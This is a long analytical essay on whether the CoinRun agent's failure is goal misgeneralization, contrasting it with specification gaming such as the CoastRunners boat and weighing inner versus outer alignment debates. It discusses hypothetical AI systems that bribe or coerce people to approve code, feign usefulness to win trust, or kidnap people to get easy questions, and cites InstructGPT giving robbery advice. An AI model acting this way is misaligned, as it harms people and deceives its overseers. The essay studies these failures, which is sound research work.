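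An easier test would use the actor's output, which gives a probability for every possible move. Researchers could show the actor the same picture with and without a coin and compare the probabilities, much as Langosco and colleagues did with the critic's estimates. This could reveal a response to the coin too small to change the agent's route.

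## The argument that this is goal misgeneralization

The argument for this label has five premises:

1. The reward was correct.
2. The agent kept its skills when the coin moved.
3. It acted towards some goal.
4. That goal was not getting the coin.
5. It scored low on the original reward.

Both teams that ran the experiment defined goal misgeneralization. The most exact part of Langosco and colleagues' definition covers what it means to act towards a goal, and the most exact part of Shah and colleagues' definition covers what it means to keep a skill. Neither team applied that part to CoinRun, so the evidence for the label is less formal.

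### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues call the reward the agent was trained on, *R*, the intended objective. In their informal definition of goal misgeneralization, the agent appears to optimize a different reward, *R*′, which they call the behavioral objective.

To decide whether a policy appears to optimize anything, they use a test from *Agents and Devices*, by Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018). A device, in this sense, is a system that one describes by a rule linking what it receives to what it does. An agent is a system that one describes by the goal it optimizes. Either description can be tried on any system, and the test compares how well they predict its behaviour:

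*p*_agt(*τ*) = Σ *p*_agt(*τ* | *R*) × *η*_agt(*R*), summed over all the reward functions *R* under consideration

*p*_dev(*τ*) = Σ *p*_dev(*τ* | *d*) × *η*_dev(*d*), summed over all the devices *d* under consideration

Here *τ* is a trajectory, the record of one attempt. The term *η*_agt(*R*) is the weight the observer gives to a reward function *R* before looking at the behaviour, and *p*_agt(*τ* | *R*) is the probability that something pursuing *R* would produce the trajectory. So *p*_agt(*τ*) is the probability of the trajectory if the policy is pursuing some reward function, and *p*_dev(*τ*) is its probability if the policy is following some fixed rule.

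Under the formal definition, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and *p*_agt(*τ*) is greater than *p*_dev(*τ*) on average over the trajectories it produces there. The observer can then infer which reward the policy is likely pursuing, because the probability of each candidate *R*, given the trajectory, is proportional to *p*_agt(*τ* | *R*) × *η*_agt(*R*).

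Langosco and colleagues worked this out for a gridworld, a 20×20 board on which a player moves one square at a time. Each possible goal was to reach a particular accessible square. They assumed that an agent makes the best move towards its goal with some probability and a different move otherwise, and they averaged over all values of that probability. They assumed that a device reacts only to the kind of square directly ahead of it.

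They then scripted four kinds of path. In the ordinary case, the player takes the shortest route to a goal in its usual place. In the misgeneralizing case, the goal has moved, but the player still takes the shortest route to the old place. In the capability failure, the player starts somewhere new and moves at random for 50 steps, unless it crosses its usual route. In the robust case, the player takes the shortest route to the goal, wherever the goal is.

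| Path | −log *p*_agt | −log *p*_dev | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Misgeneralizing | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

A smaller number in the two middle columns means a more probable path. For the misgeneralizing player the two numbers differ by 15.9, so if the logarithms are natural, its paths are about *e*^15.9, or eight million, times as probable under the agent description as under the device description. The last column is *p*_agt / (*p*_agt + *p*_dev), which assumes even prior odds. For the random walker the rounded figures give about 0.05, close to the table's 0.0674, which was presumably calculated from unrounded figures.

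The misgeneralizing player counts as an agent because it heads straight for one distant square from many starting places. A device that can only detect the square in front of it would rarely do that. The example shows that the formula classifies clear cases as expected. But the paths were written by hand to resemble how agents behaved in the team's maze experiments, so they are not evidence about any trained network.

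Read literally, the formal definition also wrongly covers a player that heads for the coin on every level but usually falls into a chasm on the way. Its reward is low, and "trying to reach the coin" may predict its moves better than any simple rule, so it can meet both conditions even though its goal is the right one. The informal version excludes this player by requiring that *R*′ differ from *R*.

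### Quick tuning

Shah and colleagues wanted a definition that would apply beyond reinforcement learning. They say a model is capable of a task in some setting if people can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with training a model from scratch. Tuning could mean a little extra training or, for a language model, a better prompt. They call this criterion provisional because it is hard to say what a capability is in a neural network.

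A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if the model does the corresponding task well without further tuning. Goal misgeneralization requires that, in the test setting, the model has the capabilities needed for the intended goal, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. The network need not contain a representation of the goal.

Shah and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that books flights for a user named Alice. It scores each flight by its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, multiplying each by a weight. Alice dislikes paying more, changing planes and flying at night, which corresponds to weights of −1, −5 and −3. In both training examples she chooses a non-stop flight over flights with a stop. Weights of 1, −5 and 2 predict the same choices, and if the assistant learns those, it will later book expensive night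 flights. Changing only these three numbers would make the assistant choose as Alice would, so it is capable of the task but has the wrong goal.

The definition by Shah and colleagues differs from the one by Langosco and colleagues mainly in requiring that the model be capable of the *intended* task. If the CoinRun agent could run to the end but couldn't make the jumps needed to reach a coin on a ledge, Shah and colleagues would call its failure to get that coin a capability failure. The agents-and-devices formula doesn't distinguish this agent from one that could reach the coin but didn't.

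### Was the reward correct?

Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires that the model received correct feedback during training. The CoinRun reward code gives points for touching the coin wherever it is, which is what the researchers who moved the coin wanted. The points the agent received were also correct, since it never earned any without touching a coin.

This premise can be hard to check in other cases. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, which gave detailed advice on how to rob a grocery store. They list it only as a possible case of goal misgeneralization. The raters had instructions to put helpfulness first during training, so they may have preferred such answers, in which case the feedback itself would have been wrong. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that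 the ratings for such answers were probably inconsistent. In CoinRun, anyone can check the premise by reading the few lines of code.

So the premise is true of both the written rule and the points the agent received, although some critics reply that the written rule had no influence beyond the training levels.

### Did the agent keep its skills?

Moving the coin doesn't change the terrain, enemies or controls, so we would expect the agent to still handle them. In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues compare this with changing the image contrast, which they present as a capability failure. Shah and colleagues make a similar comparison for an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in a 3D world by following an expert partner. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres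 in the wrong order, the agent followed that partner skilfully and lost points.

The CoinRun agent resembles the follower because it still dodged hazards and reached the end of unfamiliar levels. The only gap in the evidence is that we have no clear figure for how often it died or got stuck on levels where the coin had been moved.

The stricter requirement, that quick tuning would make the agent good at getting coins, seems never to have been tested as Shah and colleagues wrote it. Their replication trained new agents on levels with varied coin positions. This showed that the network and training method could produce a coin-seeking agent, but not that quick tuning would turn the agent that ran past the coin into one.

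The closest thing to a tuning test is an experiment in which Armstrong and colleagues retrained an agent. After training on ordinary levels, the agent explored 50 moved-coin levels for 50 steps each without receiving any reward. Their algorithm compared the images the agent had collected with rewarded and unrewarded images from training, and produced two guesses at the reward function, one for the coin and one for the right-hand side. A person chose one of the guesses, and the agent trained for another 100,000 steps on moved-coin levels with that guess as its reward.

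The further training lasted 100,000 steps, 0.05% of the 200 million in the original training, and the agent's success rate ended well above that of the standard agent. A successful attempt takes 50 to 500 steps, so 100,000 steps allow 200 to 2,000 successful attempts, which is almost certainly too few for a new network to learn the game. Most of the skill must have come from the earlier training.

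It still isn't quite the test in the definition, because Armstrong and colleagues trained no network from scratch for comparison. They also don't say how many coins a fully trained coin-seeker would get on the same levels, so it's unclear whether 71.70% counts as doing the task well. Someone could easily make the missing comparison by briefly training both the standard agent and an untrained network with the real reward on moved-coin levels.

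### A goal or a reflex?

Armstrong and colleagues' crude policy, which only switches between three rightward moves, got nearly as many moved coins as the trained agent. One could therefore object that the agent may have no goal, only a learned habit of pressing right.

However, the number of coins is a poor measure here. If the agent's goal is the end of the level, both it and the crude policy collect moved coins by accident, so their scores should be close. It is better to compare how often each reaches the end. Ordinary levels give a rough answer, because there the coin is at the end. Well-trained agents complete nearly all of them, but the Procgen team's blind policy completed only about half, so pressing right and jumping doesn't reliably get a character to the end. The figures are for different versions of the game, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

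A more elaborate reflex might explain the agent's behavior. The rule "run right, and jump when there is something in the way" links what the agent sees to what it does, so it is a device in the sense of Orseau and colleagues. A similar device in their gridworld keeps going in one direction until it meets a wall, then turns and follows it.

Orseau and colleagues allow that reactive systems can have goals. They regard a thermostat as a borderline case because describing it by a rule ("if it is too cold, start heating") is about as simple as describing it by a goal ("keep the temperature near the setting"). They also discuss the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which plays at a high level even without searching ahead. A description of the network's rule would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal.

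The CoinRun agent falls between the two. Like AlphaGo's network, its behaviour is easier to predict from a target than from its weights. But the target is so simple that a short rule might predict the behaviour almost as well, depending on how much the rule leaves out, such as timing a jump over a moving enemy or waiting for a monster to pass.

The agents-and-devices test could in principle decide this, but Langosco and colleagues ran it only on the gridworld. They acknowledge that it is usually hard to choose sensible weights for the possible goals and that the calculation soon becomes infeasible in large environments. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues also tested their method only in small gridworlds.

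Even with enough computing power, the answer would depend on which devices the observer allows. In the experiments of Orseau and colleagues, a device's move depends on the kind of square ahead (six possibilities) and its last move (four possibilities). That gives 24 situations with four possible moves in each, or 4^24 (about 10^14) fixed rules. Rules this simple, adapted to CoinRun, would probably time jumps badly, and the observer would strongly favor the agent description. The observer could instead allow every possible computer program, giving less weight to longer ones. The network itself would then be one of the devices and would predict its own moves perfectly, but its length would count heavily against it. The result would depend on whether some much shorter program plays almost as well.

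*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that any measurement of a system's agency has to be made relative to a frame of reference. If that is right, the question of whether the CoinRun agent has a goal or a reflex has no answer until someone chooses a frame, which would include choosing the devices and weights.

*Discovering Agents* (2022) treats a system as an agent if it would change its behaviour when suitably informed that its actions had different consequences. A trained network is generally not an agent on this definition, because its weights are fixed and it can't adapt. The training process is an agent, since it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. By this standard, only the training process had a goal, not the network that ran past the coin. Langosco et al. and Shah et al. use "goal" more loosely, to mean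 a description that fits the behaviour.

Shah and colleagues require there to be some non-trivial task on which the model gets a near-optimal score. Reaching the end of a level isn't trivial, since a policy that can't see fails about half the time. The agent's score is probably near-optimal, judging by how well trained agents do on ordinary levels, though a direct count on moved-coin levels would be better evidence. So the premise is reasonable if "goal" means a target that predicts what the agent does. A stricter meaning would require that the agent be better described by its aim than by any rule, and nobody has shown this for CoinRun.

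### Was the goal something other than the coin?

The argument doesn't require knowing exactly what wrong goal the agent learned. Langosco and colleagues say the existence of a plausible proxy is enough for their purposes. The invisible-coin test and the agent's jumping against the wall are already strong evidence that its goal isn't the coin.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) approaches the question through intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if it would have been just as happy with a different action, had that action also been guaranteed to produce the outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants but wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends their growth.

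Ward and colleagues turn this into a behavioural test for systems whose beliefs and preferences nobody can inspect. An observer guarantees the outcome and checks whether the system changes its behaviour. They apply the test to reported results on CoinRun. The standard agent doesn't change its policy when the coin is placed directly in front of it, so they conclude that it did not intend to get the coin. The agent that DeepMind trained on varied coin positions stops heading for the end when a coin is within reach, so by the same test it intended to get the coin.

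Ward and colleagues simplify the experiment in their description. Langosco and colleagues put coins at random reachable places, and touching a coin ends the level, so an agent with a coin directly in its path would usually hit it before it could carry on. Coins that were visible but off the route, or behind the agent, give better evidence. Ward and colleagues also point out that a full test isn't feasible, because it would have to check every combination of outcomes that includes getting the coin. They can conclude only that the coin was not a sufficient reason for the agent's policy. The agent could still have been weakly drawn to the coin, which is compatible with the premise.

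The same test would be less useful for finding out whether the agent intends to reach the end. CoinRun has no penalty for moving, so an agent that wanted only to be at the end would have no reason to behave differently if someone guaranteed that it would get there.

### Is more than half the coins a low score?

The standard agent got 59% of the moved coins in Armstrong and colleagues' test. Whether that is low depends on the comparison, and neither definition gives one. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that Langosco and colleagues formally define goal-directedness but not low reward. They add that Shah and colleagues don't specify a reference value either, though two of Shah and colleagues' examples include a random policy's score.

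Whether the CoinRun agent does well depends on the reference value, and several are in common use. It does well compared with standing still, which earns nothing. Compared with a perfect player, who would get every reachable coin, it loses about 41 points in 100. Some researchers use a scale on which a random policy scores 0 and a human scores 1. Nobody has published a human score for levels where the coin has been moved, but if we set Armstrong and colleagues' crude policy at 0 and their coin-seeking agent at 1, the standard agent scores about 0.22.

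Marklund and colleagues propose a different baseline, the value of deploying no agent, and count performance as detrimental only if it falls below that. Deploying no agent in CoinRun earns 0 and no reward is negative, so even the performance of an agent that never touched a coin would not be detrimental in this sense. For the label to apply to CoinRun, "low" has to mean low compared with what a coin-seeking agent would earn.

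The average also includes many levels where the coin lies on the route to the end, so the score on those levels is not evidence about the agent's goal. Researchers could identify the other levels in advance by running the agent with the coin invisible and noting where its route misses the coin. The score on those levels would be a much fairer test of whether the agent's reward is low, but nobody seems to have reported it.

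Armstrong and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by comparing policies instead of scores, so they don't need a threshold for low reward or a comparison between agents and devices. An agent undergoes goal misgeneralization if there is another reward, *R*′, such that the agent behaves like a maximizer of *R*′ in both training and testing, but like a maximizer of *R* only in training. For CoinRun, their *R*′ gives a reward of 1 when the agent first reaches the right of the level. The definition is still vague because it doesn't state how closely the agent's behaviour must match a maximizer's, but the trained agent is certainly closer to a policy that heads for the right than to one that heads for the coin.

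The premise therefore holds under a sensible comparison. The missing threshold matters more for borderline cases, such as an agent that goes for the coin on most levels but runs past it on a few.

### Why it isn't specification gaming

The score on the written reward also distinguishes goal misgeneralization from specification gaming. Langosco and colleagues explain in a footnote that a model that exploits a badly specified reward scores highly on it, while a model whose goal has misgeneralized scores poorly.

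The standard example of specification gaming is an agent that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described it in the 2016 post "Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild". People play to finish the race, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same few targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, yet it scored higher than human players usually do.

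Someone who saw only the scores would think the boat had played very well, but could tell from the CoinRun agent's score on moved-coin levels that something had gone wrong. In practice, monitoring the reward could therefore catch the CoinRun failure but not the boat's.

Shah and colleagues explain the difference using three objectives taken from earlier work by DeepMind's safety researchers. The *ideal objective* is what the designers have in mind. The *design objective* is their attempt to write that down, which they use to build the system. The *revealed objective* is the one that best describes what the system does. A gap between the ideal and design objectives leads to specification gaming, and a gap between the design and revealed objectives is goal misgeneralization.

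| | CoastRunners boat | CoinRun agent with the coin moved |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal objective | Finish the race | Get the coin |
| Design objective | Points for hitting targets | 10 for touching the coin |
| Revealed objective | Hit the same targets over and over | Reach the right-hand end |
| Score on the written reward | High | Low |
| Where the gap lies | Between ideal and design | Between design and revealed |

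For Shah and colleagues, a system can have several revealed objectives at once, and they can vary with the setting. On the training levels, the CoinRun agent's behaviour fits both "get the coin" and "reach the end", so no gap between the intended and revealed objectives appears until the coin is moved. The boat's failure, by contrast, was visible in its training environment.

Langosco and colleagues admit that the two kinds of failure can look alike. A designer may write a reward for a proxy that works well in training but fails in a new environment. Suppose CoinRun's designers had wanted the agent to get the coin but had coded the reward as 10 for reaching the right-hand end. An agent that ran past a moved coin to the end would then score highly on the coded reward, and the same behavior would count as a fault in the specification.

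## The argument that the reward never told the coin from its location

The CoinRun failure differs from specification gaming because the agent scores low on the coded reward. That score depends on the reward the code gives for a coin in the middle of a level. The agent never trained on such a level, so one can object that this part of the code had no effect on what it learned. The objection can be proved if the training levels meet one condition.

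### The same rewards give the same network

The real reward rule, the *coin rule*, gives 10 for touching the coin and then ends the attempt. A hypothetical *end rule* gives 10 for reaching the foot of the right-hand wall, where the coin always stands in training, and then ends the attempt. Suppose the two rules give the same reward for every move the agent could make on its training levels.

Training alternates between playing and adjusting the network. Write *w*_k for the network's weights after *k* rounds. In the next round, the agent plays with those weights and collects a batch of data, *D*_k, which consists of pictures, moves and rewards. The training method then calculates new weights from the old weights and the batch:

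*w*_(k+1) = *U*(*w*_k, *D*_k)

Chance affects the starting weights, the choice of levels and the choice of moves. If both training runs use the same random seeds, they start with the same weights. If their weights are the same after *k* rounds, both agents make the same moves on the same levels and see the same pictures. By assumption they also get the same rewards, so *D*_k is the same in both runs, and so is *w*_(k+1). This holds for every round, so the two rules produce the same network after 200 million steps.

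The proof depends on the reward rule affecting training only through the rewards the agent receives. Proximal Policy Optimization meets this condition because it uses the reward only as the number that followed each move. Shah and colleagues describe the training data of many reinforcement-learning methods in the same way, as records of a situation, an action, a reward and the next situation. With different seeds, the two rules could produce different networks, but any given network would be as likely under one rule as under the other.

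A third rule could give 10 for a coin at the foot of the wall and subtract 10 for a coin anywhere else. Nobody would want this rule, but it gives the same rewards in training and so produces the same network.

The proof shows that the way the coin rule treats moved coins cannot explain anything the agent does. It does not show that the agent had to run past the coin, because a network that went for the coin wherever it was would have earned just as much reward under all three rules.

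The result covers any learner whose only information about the goal comes from rewards, whatever its training method and whether or not it has a memory. It doesn't cover a learner with another source of information, such as the agent that Armstrong and colleagues retrained after a person chose between two guesses at the reward.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* uses a weaker condition, calling a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. Training on such levels never penalizes an agent for pursuing the proxy as well as possible, but the proxy and the true goal may still give different rewards along the way. A rule that rewarded each step to the right might favour much the same route as the coin rule, but it would reward the agent from the first step, so training would go differently and could produce a different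 network. The proof therefore applies to "reach the end" as a reward rule, but not to "move right", the target that Langosco and colleagues attribute to the actor.

The same study proves that a learner can end up with the proxy if distinguishing levels are rare enough. Let *α* be the share of training levels that are distinguishing, and let *ε* be how far the learner may fall short of the best possible average reward, with rewards scaled between 0 and 1. If *α* is no greater than *ε*, at least one policy good enough to come out of training pursues the proxy perfectly in the new setting and does badly at the true goal. In CoinRun *α* is 0, so this holds even when *ε* is 0, and an agent that performs perfectly on the original levels could still run past moved coins. The theorem doesn't give the probability of such an agent, because it leaves out inductive bias.

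### Do the levels meet the condition?

In the training levels of Langosco and colleagues, the coin is always next to the end wall, and touching the coin ends the attempt. The character can't stand at the foot of the wall without touching the coin, so a rule that rewards taking the coin and a rule that rewards reaching the end would give the reward at the same moment.

A looser version of "reach the end" might not meet the condition. If it gave a reward of 10 as soon as the character entered the last column of the level at any height, a character that jumped into the column above the coin would get the reward a few steps before touching the coin. The papers on CoinRun don't cover whether the character can do this, but anyone could check the game's source code.

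If it can, the difference in reward is small. When the fall takes ten steps, the coin rule's discounted reward is 10 × 0.999^10, or about 9.90, when the looser rule gives 10. The two training runs would no longer match number for number, so the exact proof requires the stricter end rule. The runs would probably diverge as runs with different seeds do, but the agent would learn from the difference in reward only that the reward comes at the bottom of the column. It would still have no evidence about whether the coin or its location was responsible.

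### The same problem in inverse reinforcement learning

In inverse reinforcement learning, a program watches an expert and infers which reward function the expert is pursuing. Researchers in this field have long known that several reward functions can fit the same behaviour. Langosco and colleagues compare goal misgeneralization to this problem, using a distinction from a 2016 paper by Amin and Singh.

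*Representational* unidentifiability arises because some changes to a reward function don't change which policies are better. If CoinRun gave 20 points for the coin instead of 10, the best way to play would be the same on every level, wherever the coin was, so it wouldn't matter if an observer couldn't tell the two versions apart.

*Experimental* unidentifiability is more serious. It arises when the observed behaviour is the best possible under two reward functions that would call for different behaviour in some other situation. An expert who collects the coin at the foot of the wall plays perfectly under both the coin rule and the end rule. Watching the expert on another 100,000 ordinary levels wouldn't help, because the observer needs a level with the coin somewhere else.

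The CoinRun agent has more information than such an observer because it receives the rewards, but the rewards are also the same under both rules. The agent has an easier task too, since it only has to find moves that earn reward, not work out which rule produces it.

The researchers were also in the observer's position until they moved the coin. Moving it gave them the information they lacked, but the agent learned nothing from the new levels because it did not train on them.

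### Two teams that both want the coin

A hypothetical example shows why this matters for the label. Teams A and B both want an agent that gets the coin wherever it is. They use the same network, training method, random seeds and levels, with the coin always at the foot of the end wall. Team A codes the coin rule. Team B codes the end rule as a convenient way to check whether the agent got the coin. By the proof above, they end up with the same network. Suppose this network runs past the coin when the teams move it.

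Two tests for classifying the failure give different results. The score test, which Langosco and colleagues use to separate the two kinds of failure, checks whether the agent scores well on the reward as written. The feedback test checks only whether the training rewards went to behaviour the designers wanted.

| | Team A: coin rule | Team B: end rule |
|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | Get the coin | Get the coin |
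| Rewards received in training | 10 for each coin at the wall | The same |
| Trained network | Runs past a moved coin | The same |
| Score on the team's own rule after the move | Low | High |
| Score test | Goal misgeneralization | Specification gaming |
| Feedback test | Goal misgeneralization | Goal misgeneralization |

In the recordings in *coinrun videos*, which accompany DeepMind's replication, the agent reaches the end of the level and stays there until time runs out, which earns it nothing. Under Team B's rule, the same run would earn 10 points on arrival. Team A's agent would average about 5.9 points out of 10 if it did as well as the standard agent of Armstrong and colleagues, which collected 59% of moved coins. Team B's agent would presumably average close to 10, since well-trained agents reach the end of nearly all ordinary levels.

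The labels from the score test reflect a real difference between the teams. Team A would notice the problem when its score fell, but Team B would have to watch the agent play. If both teams kept training on levels with moved coins, the two rules would start to give different rewards, because only Team A's agent would lose points by running past the coin. So Team B has a mistake in its code that Team A doesn't have.

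But that mistake has not affected the agent yet. Anyone who says Team A's agent failed because it "learned the wrong goal from a correct reward" has to give a different explanation for Team B's agent, although both agents learned the same thing from the same rewards. The score test compares a trained network with a piece of code. It is useful for deciding what to fix, but it can't explain why the network behaves as it does.

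The example shows only that a label meant to explain the agent's behaviour should be the same for both teams, not that CoinRun is a specification failure. One could call both failures goal misgeneralization, as the feedback test does, or call both specification failures, arguing that neither set of levels was good enough.

### Whether the levels are part of the objective

John Wentworth argued for a version of the second option in *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* (2020), before anyone had moved the coin. He says that outer alignment holds for a system trained in advance when doing well in training is a good proxy for doing well in deployment, and that this must be true of every possible system. If even one could do well in training and badly afterwards, he blames the objective.

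Wentworth's main example is human evolution, with natural selection as the training process and reproduction as the objective. A desire for birth control didn't reduce our ancestors' reproduction, because they had no birth control. It does reduce reproduction today, so he calls it an outer failure. Masturbation was available to our ancestors and presumably reduced their reproduction slightly, but evolution never removed it. He calls that an inner failure because better optimization in the ancestral environment would have removed it.

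The general argument defines the best policy as the one with the highest expected reward over the training situations. If a trained policy does something unwanted, either it is the best policy by this measure and the objective allowed the bad behaviour, or a better policy existed and training failed to find it. Inner failures can then come only from imperfect optimization.

In CoinRun, running to the end earns as much reward as going for the coin on every training level, so even perfect training could have produced an agent that ignored moved coins. By this argument, the fault would be an outer alignment failure for both Team A and Team B.

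Evan Hubinger, who helped introduce the distinction between inner and outer alignment, replied in the comments under Wentworth's post. Wentworth had used Hubinger's definition, and Hubinger said he had meant the expectation to be taken over all data, "not just the training data". On his account, an objective is outer aligned if every model that is optimal for it, given perfect optimization and unlimited data, behaves as intended. By this definition, outer alignment depends only on the reward function, not on the choice of training levels.

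The coin rule passes this test. Unlimited data would include levels with the coin in other places, and the best policy on those levels gets the coin. The end rule fails because the best policy under it would still run past the coin. Hubinger's definition therefore separates Team A from Team B, just as the score test does.

Wentworth objected that "unlimited data" doesn't specify how much of the data comes from training and how much from deployment. A learner that maximizes its average reward may do slightly worse in rare situations to do better in common ones, so the proportions can change which policy is best. This is a serious problem in general, but it matters less in CoinRun. When the coin is in view, an agent can go for it on every level without doing worse on any other. The proportions would matter mainly when the coin is out of sight and the agent has to guess where to look. We can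 therefore say fairly definitely what the coin rule would teach an agent with unlimited data from both training and deployment.

Another commenter thought that Wentworth's definition would make almost every failure an outer alignment failure. Training never covers every situation an agent will meet, so any mistake in a new situation could count as a fault in the training setup. Wentworth answered that outer alignment does not require training and deployment to be identical, only that the method can handle the kinds of difference we care about. That makes the definition less extreme, but it also makes part of what he calls the outer problem depend on the method. In CoinRun, changing the network or training method might have produced an agent that went for the coin after training on the same levels, and it seems odd to call that a change in the objective.

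After this discussion, Wentworth added an update to his post. He had concluded that his critics counted generalization errors under "inner alignment" rather than "outer alignment". He thought this division reasonable but found the names misleading. He restated his argument in those terms, saying that outer alignment, no generalization error and full optimization together guarantee alignment.

This version suits CoinRun better than a choice between two labels. The coin rule is what the designers wanted, and the agent trained well enough to complete nearly all ordinary levels, but it generalized badly. Much of the apparent disagreement between Wentworth and Hubinger was therefore about how to classify that kind of error, and they hardly disagreed about how it arises.

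### Rewards the agent never received

Rohin Shah defended the usual label, goal misgeneralization, in 2023. He was sceptical about sorting failures into outer and inner ones, but thought that some cases were clear, including CoinRun. He pointed out that comparing a system with its design objective requires knowing what reward the designers would have given in situations that never came up in training. Usually somebody has to choose an answer, but in CoinRun the objective is a short program, and people agree about what reward it would give for a coin in the middle of a level.

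One commenter replied that we often do know what the reward would have been, because we can run the reward code or ask the people who give the ratings. He thought the main problem was that a reward for a situation outside training doesn't affect the final model, so it makes no sense to use it to classify that model's failures. Shah accepted this as another reason to be sceptical of the approach.

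The reply is right about causes, as the proof shows. But it doesn't overturn Shah's verdict on CoinRun, because he also considered a classification that uses only the feedback given in training. Under that classification, a failure is outer if the feedback was bad, and inner if the feedback was good but the system still generalized badly. The actual CoinRun agent received points only for getting the coin, so its failure is inner by this classification too. The two methods disagree only about a case like Team B, where the code is wrong but the rewards in training were all deserved.

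Shah also pointed out that if feedback would be wrong only on inputs that never appear in training, correcting it doesn't change the trained system. Team B could replace its rule with Team A's, train again on the same levels and get the same agent.

The feedback test also has a weakness. A commenter on Wentworth's post described a reward function that gives 100 points for walking into lava, when training contains no lava. This function is fine if judged only on the training situations, and a policy that later walks into lava scores well on it. The commenter objected that both could count as aligned. A designer would want to know about the points for lava before using the function again, and the feedback test would not reveal them.

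Shah also considered a stricter definition, in which feedback is good only if it rewards the right behaviour done for the right reasons. If the CoinRun agent was already heading for the end during training, every 10 points it received rewarded the right behaviour done for the wrong reason. The feedback would then be bad for both teams, and CoinRun would count as an outer failure. However, no reward based only on what the character does could meet this standard on the original levels. Somebody would have to look inside the network to find out why the agent was moving right.

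### When people give the rewards

Shah's confidence about CoinRun depends on the reward being written in code. Suppose instead that a person watches the agent play and presses a button worth 10 points whenever the character completes the task. On the training levels, the person presses it each time the character touches the coin at the wall, so the agent receives the same rewards as before and training produces the same network.

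It is unclear how the rater would have scored a character that ran past a coin in the middle of a level and reached the end. A rater who thinks the task is getting the coin would withhold the points, but one who thinks it is finishing the level might press the button. The rater may never have considered the question, and the decision could depend on the instructions or on how closely the rater was watching. The score test therefore has no definite result until someone decides which hypothetical rater to use. The feedback test still works, since every reward in training followed a collected coin.

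InstructGPT, the OpenAI language model that advised a user on stealing from a grocery store, is a real case of this kind. Shah and colleagues suggest that its training included few harmful questions. "Give an informative answer" would then have fitted the training as well as the intended goal, which was to be informative only when the question was harmless. Harmful questions correspond to the moved coins in CoinRun.

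But if the raters saw harmful questions and preferred the informative answers, the feedback would be at fault under both tests. Shah and colleagues did not choose a label because they couldn't rule this out. Choosing one would require the actual ratings of harmful questions.

Even complete records wouldn't always be enough. Shah and colleagues imagine a company that trains an AI system to write pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). Programmers compare the proposals, and the system learns from their judgments. It ends up pursuing clicks on the "merge" button, which programmers use to accept a change, and eventually steals money to bribe people into clicking. Shah and colleagues call this a misgeneralized goal. That is right if the objective was to write changes that programmers would judge useful. But if the objective was simply to get programmers to click the button, the system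 is doing well on it, and the objective was wrong.

A few months before he published these views in 2023, Shah put a similar case to more than ten full-time alignment researchers. In his version, people judged every pull request correctly during training, but after deployment the system forced captive humans to approve useless changes. Most of the researchers called this outer misalignment. He then added that the system had written useful code in training only to trick people into trusting it, and almost everyone called that inner misalignment. Since the second story only adds a detail to the first, the researchers' answers were inconsistent. Shah found that people changed their minds quickly, so their answers are evidence of first impressions more than of considered views.

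*On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment*, a short forum post, attributes the confusion in its title to narrow tasks. Its example is a system that gets points for correct answers and kidnaps people to make them ask easy questions. One could blame the reward for not penalizing kidnapping, or say that a question-answering reward shouldn't have to mention kidnapping. The post proposes deciding in advance which duties belong to the reward function and which to the training process.

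For CoinRun, that division is easy to make. The reward function had to give points for taking the coin, and it did. The training process, including the levels, had to show the agent that the coin mattered and its location did not. These duties are harder to separate with a human rater, whose judgments are the only statement of the goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* assumes that a reliable reward will be available on distinguishing levels once someone finds them, and warns that real reward functions may be wrong in those unusual cases. CoinRun's code already satisfies this assumption.

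### Incomplete feedback and incorrect feedback

The researchers who use the label accept much of the argument against it. Shah and colleagues write that goal misgeneralization arises "not because the feedback data was incorrect, but because it was underspecified", meaning that several goals were consistent with the same feedback.

Langosco and colleagues likewise treat this kind of gap as one of two prerequisites for goal misgeneralization. The training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and there must be a proxy that later diverges from the intended goal. They say that meeting both conditions is not sufficient. But it isn't a reason to refuse the label that the rewards couldn't separate the coin from its location, because that means the case meets one of the conditions especially well.

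It would also lead to an odd classification of other cases. In a gridworld that Shah and colleagues built, an agent earns a point for each apple and loses one when a monster hits it. It can also pick up shields, which protect it but earn no points. They trained one agent on attempts of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on attempts of 200 steps. Once the monsters were gone, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples.

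A rule that gave points for shields would have produced different rewards from the start, so the proof for CoinRun doesn't apply here. Shah and colleagues emphasize that the agent had the information it needed to tell the goals apart, since it got points for eating apples and never for shields. It still learned to overvalue shields because that worked well enough in short attempts.

In Langosco and colleagues' keys-and-chests game, the agent earned points only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in levels with twice as many chests as keys. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it didn't need. Here too, a reward for keys would have differed from the real one during training. If we kept the label only for cases where the rewards could have corrected the agent, it would cover the shield and key collectors but not the CoinRun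 agent, which is the best-known example.

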